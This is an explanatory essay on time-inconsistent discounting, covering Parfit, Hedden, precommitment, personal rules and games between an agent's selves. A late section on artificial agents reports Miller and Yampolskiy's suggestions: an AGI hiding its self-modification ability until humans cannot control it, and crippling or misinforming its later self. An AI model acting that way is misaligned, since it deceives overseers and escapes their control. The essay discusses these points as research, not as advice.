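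Continuity makes the problem harder to avoid. It holds completely at every delay while the person lives, so counting it as a separate reason for concern has the same effect as adding a permanent trait. Suppose that all of someone's traits fade by half each year. If connectedness is their only reason for concern, they discount exponentially and their selves agree. If continuity counts for half of their concern, their weights become 0.75 after one year, 0.625 after two and so on, as in the example with permanent traits. Parfit says that both relations matter, so on his view a person's selves can disagree even if all their traits fade at the same rate.

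Ahmed considers other ways of including continuity. It could be a condition for any concern at all, but then connectedness alone would set the weights during the person's life, and ties that fade at different rates would still make present and future selves disagree. Or the agent could weight each later self by the chance of being continuous with it. That chance might well fall at a constant rate, but this is discounting for uncertainty, which gives no reason to care less about a distant self that one is certain to become.

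### Possible replies to Ahmed

One reply is that nobody knows how fast their memories and traits will fade, so people might reasonably assume a single overall rate. Ahmed answers that Parfit's standard should also apply to someone who did know. In any case, knowing that some ties last longer than others is enough to make an agent's discount rate fall with delay.

Podgorski finds the mathematics needlessly elaborate. If two people's ties fade in the same way until one develops Alzheimer's disease, their justified discount rates then differ, so at least one person's rate must have changed. This shows that Parfit's reasons do not in general support exponential discounting, but not that they make an agent exploitable. A rate change that comes at a known date and affects all traits equally leaves the selves in agreement, as in the example of adolescence.

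Time invariance, which Ahmed and Podgorski call "stationarity", is the premise that the agent discounts in the same way at every date. An agent with an anchored hyperbola escapes exploitation by violating it. Ahmed objects that how long someone has already lived should not affect how much they care about their future now. Podgorski replies that a person who denies that time invariance is required need only say that it is permissible for patience to change with age, not that anything justifies the change.

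According to Podgorski, Pettigrew replies that the ties themselves may vary. A person who knows that they will change less between Monday and Tuesday than between Friday and Saturday has a reason to discount the next day less on Monday than on Friday. But this only partly answers Ahmed, because ties that vary with the date make the selves agree only if they also multiply. And in the example with permanent traits, the ties are the same at every date, so an agent that sets its weights equal to its ties must be time-invariant, and a dealer can exploit it.

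Parfit has a better reply, which is that he permits a person to discount in line with connectedness but does not require it. If any weight between the degree of connectedness and full concern is permissible, the self in year 1 can rationally give year 2 a weight of 0.83, since this is more than their connectedness of 0.75. The same is true of every later self in that example. Whenever the discount rate falls with delay, an anchored schedule gives later years at least as much weight, relative to the present, as a schedule that restarts.

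So Parfit's reasons are compatible with a fixed schedule but do not support its particular weights. They cannot explain why the self in year 1 should use 0.83 instead of 0.75 or 1, and that self may still follow its own ties if it prefers.

Followers of Parfit already treat a distant self as in some respects like another person, so the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma also helps them resist the inference that someone who can be exploited is irrational.

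### Selves as separate subjects of rationality

In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden takes the comparison with other people much further. Hedden argues that, when we judge someone's rationality, the relation between two time-slices, or selves, of one person is not importantly different from that between time-slices of different people.

In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical notice of Hedden's later book, Lenman identifies two central claims in the book. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality applies at a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that when someone works out what attitudes they ought to have, their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

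One of Hedden's arguments, which Podgorski summarises, starts from the common view that what is rational for someone depends on their own perspective. On this view, two people with the same mental states are equally rational, even if one is unknowingly drinking poison. Hedden thinks the relevant perspective is the person's current one, which excludes what they wanted ten years ago much as it excludes what other people want.

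Hedden's other argument concerns puzzles about identity. Suppose a machine scans and destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the original person has travelled or died. If being rational meant discounting consistently over one's life, we would have to settle that dispute before we could say whether the copy could rationally discount differently from the original. Hedden finds this implausible, since we seem able to judge the copy by its present attitudes.

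The second argument may also count against requirements that apply at a single time. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, observes that similar puzzles about identity arise there. It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its opposite, but not for two agents to hold one belief each, and in some strange cases it is unclear how many agents there are. If doubts about identity don't lead us to give up the ban on contradictory beliefs, they are a weak reason to give up all requirements that apply over time.

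If Hedden is right, the self in year 10 that takes 100 units instead of waiting for 150 is no more at fault than a stranger who would do the same, so there is no irrationality for a fixed schedule to correct. But the thesis also removes an objection to fixed schedules. Time invariance compares an agent's preferences at different dates, so it cannot be a requirement of reason either, and an agent that grows more patient as it moves away from its anchor date is not irrational for doing so.

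Hedden's thesis does not depend on how close the selves are, because synchronicity applies even to selves a minute apart. The ties Parfit describes, by contrast, are strong between today and tomorrow and weak across forty years. Hedden's claim concerns how to assess a self's rationality and leaves open how much that self should care about its successors. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* describes a more extreme view, on which the stages of one life are as deeply separate as different people, so discounting one's own future well-being is like discounting someone else's.

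Temporal neutrality, which weights all times equally, is the other extreme. Callender describes it as favoring the whole person, extended through time, over the demands of any momentary self. A fixed schedule with uneven weights is an awkward middle position between the two extremes, since it applies one momentary self's ranking to the whole life that follows.

### Agency, plans and shared projects

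Many activities people value take longer than a moment. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a university degree. A student must choose a subject and complete years of courses, which seems to require a stable intention. If each self were free to ignore what the others had decided, it is hard to see how anyone would finish a degree.

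A time-slice theorist can answer that stable intentions don't need a special requirement to support them. A student halfway through a degree can finish it in half the time another would take from the start, so a self that cares at all about the future has its own reason to carry on. This answer works when the remaining sacrifice is small compared with the benefits. It does not cover the hyperbolic agent that saved for a house and gave up in year 5. A time-slice theorist has to say that none of that agent's selves acted irrationally.

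*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one requirement that applies over time, namely that people fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who has decided to spend the summer abroad must at some point decide where. It may be fine not to have decided yet on any given day in spring, so the fault lies in letting all the days pass without deciding and may not show up on any one of them. The article also explores whether requirements that apply only at a single time could explain this.

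Podgorski offers another reply in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, which is about belief. He argues that requirements over time govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine requirements of this kind. Reasoning is a process, and one can do it badly by losing track of the argument halfway through. A time-slice theorist might accept such requirements but treat them as derivative, holding that a way of reasoning is good only because it tends to produce attitudes that are rational at each time.

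Weighing two options takes time, so a self that existed for only an instant would hardly be an agent. This is a fair objection to treating instants as complete agents, but a self that lasted an afternoon could deliberate, and it might still disagree with a self ten years later.

These replies show that rationality over time probably requires an agent to finish a train of thought, to settle the details of a plan and perhaps not to drop a plan for no reason. None of these requirements implies that the self in year 10 must use the discount weights of the self in year 0. An agent can reason carefully, fill in the details of all its plans and still revise one because it now weights the years ahead differently.

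If weights depend on ties between selves, shared projects also matter because they strengthen those ties. An intention and the later act that carries it out directly tie two selves together. According to Podgorski, Pettigrew also counts the bond that forms when one self benefits from another's sacrifice. A self that inherits five years of savings for a house is therefore more closely tied to its predecessors than it would have been without the savings. Selves that cooperate on common plans strengthen their ties and so give one another more reason for concern. This gives an agent that values its long projects a reason to start cooperating, but not a reason to adopt any particular schedule.

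### The moral standing of binding a later self

If present and future selves can disagree without either being irrational, a present self that binds later ones cannot claim to be correcting their mistakes. By its own standards, it does best if later selves keep the weights it now gives to each date. That gives it a motive for binding them, but it also needs a moral justification, as it would for binding another person.

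Parfit thinks that great imprudence is not always irrational, so he proposes to condemn it as morally wrong. In his example, a boy starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy's attitude to his future self is rather like his attitude to the aged parents of his friends. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and need others to protect their interests. He adds that people have no general right to stop someone from acting irrationally, but they do have a right to stop serious wrongdoing. He concedes the familiar objections to coercion, that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to recognise those mistakes.

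One could defend a fixed schedule on the grounds that it protects later selves. A self in year 10 that takes 100 units at once deprives the self in year 11 of 150. An earlier self that prevents this is protecting a third party. An anchored hyperbola gives later years more relative weight than a restarted one, so binding a self in this way always favours the selves that come after it.

But concern for future selves who have no say in the schedule supports something closer to equal weights for all selves. The self that anchors a hyperbola in year 0 gives its own year full weight and the next year only half. It would take 100 units immediately rather than leave 150 for the self in year 1, yet it would stop the self in year 10 from making the same choice at the expense of the self in year 11. The moral argument might justify restraining the self in year 10, but it cannot justify letting the self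 in year 0 favor itself in this way.

If the selves in years 10 and 11 were separate people, making the first give up 100 so that the second could have 150 would need more justification than a larger total, because the second's gain would not compensate the first. The view that the boundaries between lives matter morally is known as the separateness of persons. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggested that different views of identity support different moral claims. According to Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit thought his own view of identity should lead us to deny the importance of this separateness. Steuwer disputes that Parfit's view has such implications for morality. If Parfit is right, the sacrifice in year 10 is easier to justify, but so is any similar sacrifice that one person makes for another.

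A different defence would treat adopting a schedule as a kind of promise. Parfit thinks it plausible that weaker ties between a person's earlier and later selves weaken a commitment, just as they reduce guilt. A Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit also notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, someone can object that I can commit only my present self. An agent that adopts a fixed schedule makes the second kind of commitment. If the force of that commitment depends on ties between selves, it will be weakest for the most distant ones.

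Parfit's best-known example of such a commitment is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will never consent, even if he begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her to think of the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self".

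The Russian can say this because he expects to lose something he now regards as part of who he is. The year-0 self can't make the same complaint against the year-10 self, because both have the same tastes and the same hyperbolic discount function, and each gives most weight to its own present. If discounting in that way is corruption, the year-0 self was already corrupt when it set the schedule.

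## Holding later selves to the schedule, and managing without one

Parfit's Russian cannot rely on his later self to share his ideals. An agent that adopts a fixed schedule in year 0 has a similar problem, because adopting the schedule does not make its year-10 self use the year-0 weights.

### What counts as fixing the schedule

Suppose the agent with the delay-based hyperbola (k = 1) wants its year-10 self to wait for 150 units in year 11 instead of taking 100 immediately. It could change the later self's preferences by giving it weights tied to dates. It could restrict the later self's options, for example by arranging for no payout in year 10. Or it could resolve to wait and hope that the later self keeps the resolution, even though that self would prefer to break it.

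If any of these methods works, the agent ends up with 150 units, so this choice alone doesn't show which method it used, but its response to an unexpected offer would. Suppose that in year 10 someone also offers it 40 units at once or 70 a year later. A self that uses the weights fixed in year 0 values these at 3.6 and 5.8, so it waits. A self that still counts delays from the present values them at 40 and 35 and takes the 40, because neither the restriction nor the resolution covered this offer.

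Only a change in the later self's preferences fixes the schedule, because all the selves then use the same weights for every choice that comes up. Restrictions and resolutions can produce some of the same choices, but the selves still disagree. In year 10, a restricted self would pay up to 25 units to be free of the restriction, while a self with anchored weights would pay nothing.

### Precommitment and consistent planning

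People can't simply rewrite their discount weights. Strotz described two strategies for those who have learned to distrust their own plans. In precommitment, they bind their future self irrevocably or arrange a penalty for departing from the plan. In consistent planning, they accept that later selves will follow their own preferences, and they choose the best plan that those selves will carry out.

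A penalty need not cost much. In the choice between 100 and 150, the self in year 10 prefers the 100 by 25 units, so an immediate fine of just over 25 for taking it will make that self wait, and the agent never pays the fine. The self in year 0 values the 150 at 3.4 more than the 100, so it would give up as much as 3.4 to set up the fine. If the fine fell due a year after the choice, it would have to be over 50, because the later self discounts fines too. A fine that is too small makes things worse, since the agent takes the 100 and also pays the fine.

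Penalties also work badly when the agent learns something new. Suppose the fine is 30 units, and in year 9 the agent learns that the 150 has only a 50% chance of arriving. In year 10 it takes the 100 and pays the fine, leaving 70 units, worth 6.4 to the self in year 0. An agent with anchored weights would also take the 100 but pay no fine, so its choice would be worth 9.1 to the self in year 0.

Ainslie reviews evidence that animals and people precommit. Pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent them from later choosing between a small portion of food at once and a larger one after a delay. People set themselves deadlines for term papers and unpleasant medical tests, and buy tempting goods in small packages even when large ones are much better value. Some of the evidence has other possible explanations. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol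 in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home, but they may simply have been short of cash.

An agent can use consistent planning without any way of binding its later self. It treats its future disobedience as a limit on what it can achieve, alongside its budget. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person being in conflict with their future self, as long as they take the conflict into account.

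### A game with two selves

Lattimore and Hutter compare consistent planning with fixed weights in an example with three time steps. The first self can stop and take 4 units, or take 1 unit and go on. If it goes on, the second self can take 3 units at once, or take 1 unit and get another 3 at the last step. The first self weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights the last two steps by 3 and 1.

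| What the agent does | Units at each step | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Goes on, then takes 3 at once | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Goes on, then waits for the last step | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent expects its later self to follow the plan. It goes on, intending to wait, but the second self takes the 3 units at once, which is worth only 5 to the first self. If the agent foresees this, it stops and gets 8. If both selves must use the first self's weights, the agent goes on and waits, which is worth 9 to the first self.

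All three of these values use the first self's weights, so keeping those weights naturally gives the best result. By its original weights, the second self gets 6 when the weights are fixed, instead of the 9 it could have had.

But the second self can get 9 only if the first self is naive. A first self with foresight stops, which leaves the second with nothing. Fixed weights are better for both selves than foresight, giving the first 9 instead of 8 and the second 6 instead of 0. Precommitment would have the same result. The first self would give up as much as half a unit at the first step to remove the option of taking 3 immediately.

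The first self's weights are odd because they fall and then rise again, but a hyperbolic agent can be in the same position. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can take 52 units now, or let its next self, a year from now, choose between 100 immediately and 160 a year after that. By the first self's weights, the outcome is worth 50 if the agent is naive, 52 if it has foresight and 53.3 if its weights are fixed.

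### Resolutions that both selves can defend

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen discusses Strotz's distinction between myopic choice, which ignores what later selves will do, and sophisticated choice, which fits the plan to what they will want. He defends an alternative he calls resolute choice, in which later selves fit their choices to the plan.

The later self needs a reason to do this. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a resolute agent can defend its plan both when it makes the plan and when it has to act, because coordinating over time saves resources that both selves value. Lattimore and Hutter's game fits this description well, since both selves would rather go on and wait than stop, but can do so only if the first self can rely on the second not to take the 3 units.

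An obvious objection is that the first self has already gone on by the time the second self chooses. Taking the 3 units is then worth 9 to the second self and waiting is worth 6, and nothing it does can make the first self stop instead. The defence seems to give a good reason to be a resolute agent, but it is less clear that it gives the second self a reason to wait.

McClennen's defence also supports much less than a fixed schedule. In the choice between 100 and 150, the self in year 10 gains nothing from keeping a resolution to wait, because it could take the 100 whether or not an earlier self trusted it. In the house example, the self in year 5 values building at −5 and would prefer that the agent had never started saving.

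In the two trades based on Ahmed's example, the hyperbolic agent accepted one trade in year 0 and another in year 10, though both selves would have preferred no trades. A resolute agent could therefore refuse both and defend this to each self. The anchored agent accepts only the first trade. The self in year 10, by its original weights, likes that outcome even less than accepting both trades (125 against 130). So a resolution that both selves can defend prevents the loss they share, but it doesn't impose the first self's weights.

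It is not entirely clear whether a resolute self still prefers to break its resolution. If it does, it acts against its preferences when it keeps the resolution. If making the plan changed its preferences, they now depend on its past plans, and it may still use its old weights for anything it didn't plan for.

### Personal rules

Ainslie objects that most economic models of self-control leave out the ordinary case in which someone faces a temptation, pays full attention to it and declines. In these models, the person has a separate source of willpower or can rule out the tempting option just before choosing. He thinks people need nothing beyond their existing discount curves to resist temptation, if they treat each choice as a test case for similar choices later.

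The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence first. If this person comes to believe that spending the money today means spending it every time, they will see today's indulgence as giving up every later contribution as well as this one.

Suppose the hyperbolic agent can take either 100 units immediately or 150 a year later, every year, and expects to repeat this year's choice in later years. The table gives the total value of always taking the 100 and of always waiting.

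| Number of yearly choices, including this one | Always takes 100 | Always waits for 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 150 | 125 |
| 4 | 208.3 | 192.5 |
| 8 | 271.8 | 274.3 |
| 12 | 310.3 | 327.0 |

The agent waits when eight or more choices are bundled together. It already prefers to wait in the choices at least two years away, and together these outweigh the attraction of 100 units now. Bundling wouldn't change what an exponential agent does, because that agent ranks the two options the same way in every year.

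Ainslie argues that pure hyperbolic curves explain this kind of self-control better than quasi-hyperbolic ones, but the effect of bundling doesn't seem to favour either kind of curve. With Laibson's values (β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99), a quasi-hyperbolic agent waits once two choices are at stake.

A personal rule of this kind changes only what the agent expects to follow from its choice, not its weights or options. It also leads to different choices than an anchored schedule does. Ada, whose hyperbola starts in year 0, takes the 100 in that year and waits in later ones. An agent with a rule of always waiting waits from the start, so its choices are consistent without depending on an anchor date.

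The rule is fragile, however, because the present self would most like to take the 100 now and have all its later selves wait. With eight choices at stake, that is worth 299.3 to it. Ainslie compares the selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that a person's will arises from a relationship of this kind. Each self is tempted to find a reason why today doesn't count, and Ainslie thinks much temptation consists of looking for such loopholes.

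The rule can also fail if the agent knows when the offers will end. In the last year, the choice can't affect any later ones, so the agent takes the 100. The self in the year before knows this will happen whatever it does, so it takes the 100 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The rule therefore works best if the series has no definite end, or if the selves don't reason so far ahead.

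Ainslie accepts that his account can't predict a single choice from a person's incentives. Given the same weights and the same offers, an agent will take the 100 now if it expects its later selves to do the same whatever it chooses, but will wait if it believes its choice sets a precedent.

### Selves as players

Consistent planning has a general form in game theory. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's life as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but uses its own list of weights to value all rewards from then on.

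A policy for this game is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no self could do better by changing only its own action while the others keep to the policy. This includes histories the policy would never lead to, so a plan can't depend on a later self doing something it wouldn't want to do when the time came. In the game with two selves, the equilibrium is for the first self to stop, and for the second to take the 3 units at once if it gets the chance.

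When the game has a last step, one can find an equilibrium by working backwards from it. An endless game has no last step, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that it still has an equilibrium under the conditions of their consistency theorem. They cut the game off after some step by setting all later rewards to zero, find an equilibrium of this shorter game, and repeat this for later and later cut-offs. As there are only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, infinitely many of these equilibria prescribe the same actions at the first step. Of those, infinitely many also prescribe the same actions at the second, and so on. Putting these shared actions together gives a policy for the endless game. No self can gain by departing from it, because the rewards after a late enough cut-off hardly matter to any self.

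An agent that follows such an equilibrium can behave unlike any agent with a single list of weights. Lattimore and Hutter show this by adding a coin toss before their game. If the coin lands one way, the game is unchanged, and the agent stops because its next self would take the 3 units. If it lands the other way, the tempting option pays 1 unit instead of 3, so the next self would wait and the agent goes on. The agent therefore picks 4 units at once over the sequence 1, 1, 3 in the first case and does the reverse in the second. No single list of weights leads to both choices, which differ because of an option the agent doesn't want any of its selves to take.

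In *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) study saving decisions and look for a simpler kind of equilibrium, in which the same rule always sets spending according to current wealth. They prove that one exists for quasi-hyperbolic savers even when the return on savings is certain. For more general delay-based schedules, their proof requires some randomness in the return, and without it some cases have no such equilibrium.

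### A reward that nobody collects

A game between selves can also have several equilibria. An example is Lattimore and Hutter's agent that counts only rewards from this year and the next. It can collect a single reward, which is worth 1/2 in year 1, 2/3 in year 2, 3/4 in year 3 and so on. If the agent is naive, it puts off collecting the reward forever.

Suppose instead that each self correctly predicts what the next one will do. If the next self is going to collect the reward, it is better to wait, because the reward will have grown. If the next self is not going to collect it, it is better to collect now, because a reward two years away has no weight. So the policy must alternate between collecting and waiting, which leaves only two possibilities:

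- Collect in odd years and wait in even ones. The agent gets 1/2 in year 1.
- Collect in even years and wait in odd ones. The agent gets 2/3 in year 2.

The first self prefers the even-year policy, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it can choose between the equilibria because it moves first. But the self in year 2 could also regard itself as the first to move. It would then wait, because under the even-year policy it collects 2/3, while under the odd-year policy the self in year 3 collects 3/4. If every self reasons this way, the agent is back to never collecting the reward.

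This gives the selves a coordination problem that foresight can't solve, since each needs to know which equilibrium the others are following. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the selves might choose "surprisingly understudied", and they see it as another reason to use time-consistent weights. A fixed schedule may still allow several best policies, but every self values them equally. For example, an agent whose two-year horizon is anchored in year 1 collects 2/3 in year 2, and an agent that discounts exponentially at 10 per cent collects 3/4 in year 3.

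In practice, many game-playing programs search only a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have a short horizon that moves forward as they play. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs seldom get into serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged in a way that would cause it.

### When small disagreements are harmless

Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on how much the first self can lose if the agent is naive and each self acts on its own best plan. The distance between two consecutive selves is the sum of the differences between their weights on all dates still ahead of both. The first self loses at most the sum of the distances between consecutive selves, up to the point where nothing the first self cares about remains.

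The proof bounds the loss added each time one self hands over to the next. The next self may switch to a new plan if, by that self's own weights, it is at least as good as the old one. The new plan may be worse by the previous self's weights, but only because the two selves' lists of weights differ. Since every reward is between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.01 in one date's weight can account for a loss of at most 0.01. Each handover therefore adds at most the distance between the two lists to the loss.

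The bound is useful only if the lists are suitably scaled, because rescaling a list changes its distance from the others without changing any choices.

The bound shows that small errors, such as rounding the weights, do little harm. It also applies to agents that can plan only so far ahead. Suppose an agent has a fixed exponential schedule with a rate of 10 per cent, but ignores everything more than 50 years away. The weights of all future years add up to 10, and the bound on the loss is less than 0.1. If the agent can plan 100 years ahead, the bound falls below 0.001. With the anchored hyperbola, the bound stays at about 0.7 whether the agent plans 50 years ahead or 5,000, because the distant weights are too large to ignore.

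The bound is no reassurance either for an agent that restarts the hyperbola with k = 1 every year, because the distance between one self and the next is then 1, as much as the whole weight of the present year. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the loss comes very close to the bound. In that case, each self gives no weight to its own step, so it keeps putting off rewards for slightly better ones, and the first self loses almost everything it hoped for.

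An agent whose discount weights are already nearly consistent has little reason to make them exactly consistent. It may sometimes change its plans, but its first self will lose little when it does.

### Agents with weights that someone can rewrite

The designer of an artificial agent can write a fixed schedule into it, and an agent that can edit its own program might do this for itself. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities about as general as a human's, that starts with a hyperbolic schedule. They suggest that it could change the weight of an outcome t periods ahead from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. This is the usual hyperbola with delay measured from the date of the change.

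The AGI's reason for doing so is the one Kosoy gave, that its current values do best if later selves share them. But Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why it might leave its weights alone:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its own goals.
- It may dislike changing its goals, or be able to make the change only by giving up something else it values.
- It may have an easier way to bind its later self.
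- It may want to hide its ability to change itself until humans can no longer control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do. Because the universe is expanding, even a few nanoseconds' delay in claiming distant resources would put some of them out of reach for ever.

The last two are reasons to put off the change, but a hyperbolic agent's later self would choose a later anchor date. Delay is harmless only if it is very short or the agent can commit in advance to an earlier anchor date.

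Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AGI could take drastic steps to bind its later self, such as reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting its information, so that it would defer to its more capable predecessor. They admit that this is dangerous and would fail if the later self faced too many situations for the earlier one to plan for.

Two copies of an agent may also disagree about how long ago they fixed their schedule, because time passes more slowly for a clock that has travelled very fast or been near a black hole. Suppose one copy travels to another solar system and returns after 50 years have passed at home but only 10 for the traveller. Under the anchored hyperbola, the copy at home discounts the coming year at 2.0 per cent and the traveller at 9.1 per cent. If each can have 100 units now or 105 in a year, the copy at home waits and the traveller takes the 100. They could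 avoid this by agreeing to count time on one clock, such as one at home, though the traveller would then have to work out what that clock reads.

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to choose time-consistent ones. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* gives a practical reason to do so. It treats an agent whose discount factor changes over time as a series of players, and gives a method for finding an equilibrium when the factor approaches a limit (apart from certain limits at which different policies tie). But it also proves that, in general, no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size can determine whether an equilibrium can begin with a given action. Such an algorithm does exist when the discount factor is constant.

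The equilibrium can also be bad for every self. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is and collect 4 units at every step. It can also alternate between 0 and 10 units, or collect 4 units once and then move permanently to a place that gives 3 at every step. The first self multiplies a reward's value by 0.1 for each step of delay, and all later selves multiply it by 0.8.

The first self would most like to stay for ever, which it values at 4.44. But it knows that the next self will start alternating, beginning with a step that yields no reward, so staying now is worth only 4.10. Moving is worth 4.33, so it moves. Each later self then gets 3 units a step, worth 15 by its own weights. If every self had used the first self's discount factor, the agent would have stayed and collected 4 units a step. The later selves would have valued that at 20, even by their original factor.

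Moghimi and colleagues avoid conflict between selves by anchoring the agent's schedule at the start. They also allow for agents that care about risk, and for these a fixed schedule is not enough. Suppose an agent cares only about whether its weighted total reaches 10. If it already has 9, it should take a certain 1 over a gamble that could yield 5, but if it has only 5, it should gamble. A later self that knew the date and the weights, but not what the agent had collected so far, could not tell which to choose. Moghimi and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a running record of its past rewards and use it, along with the date, to decide what to do.
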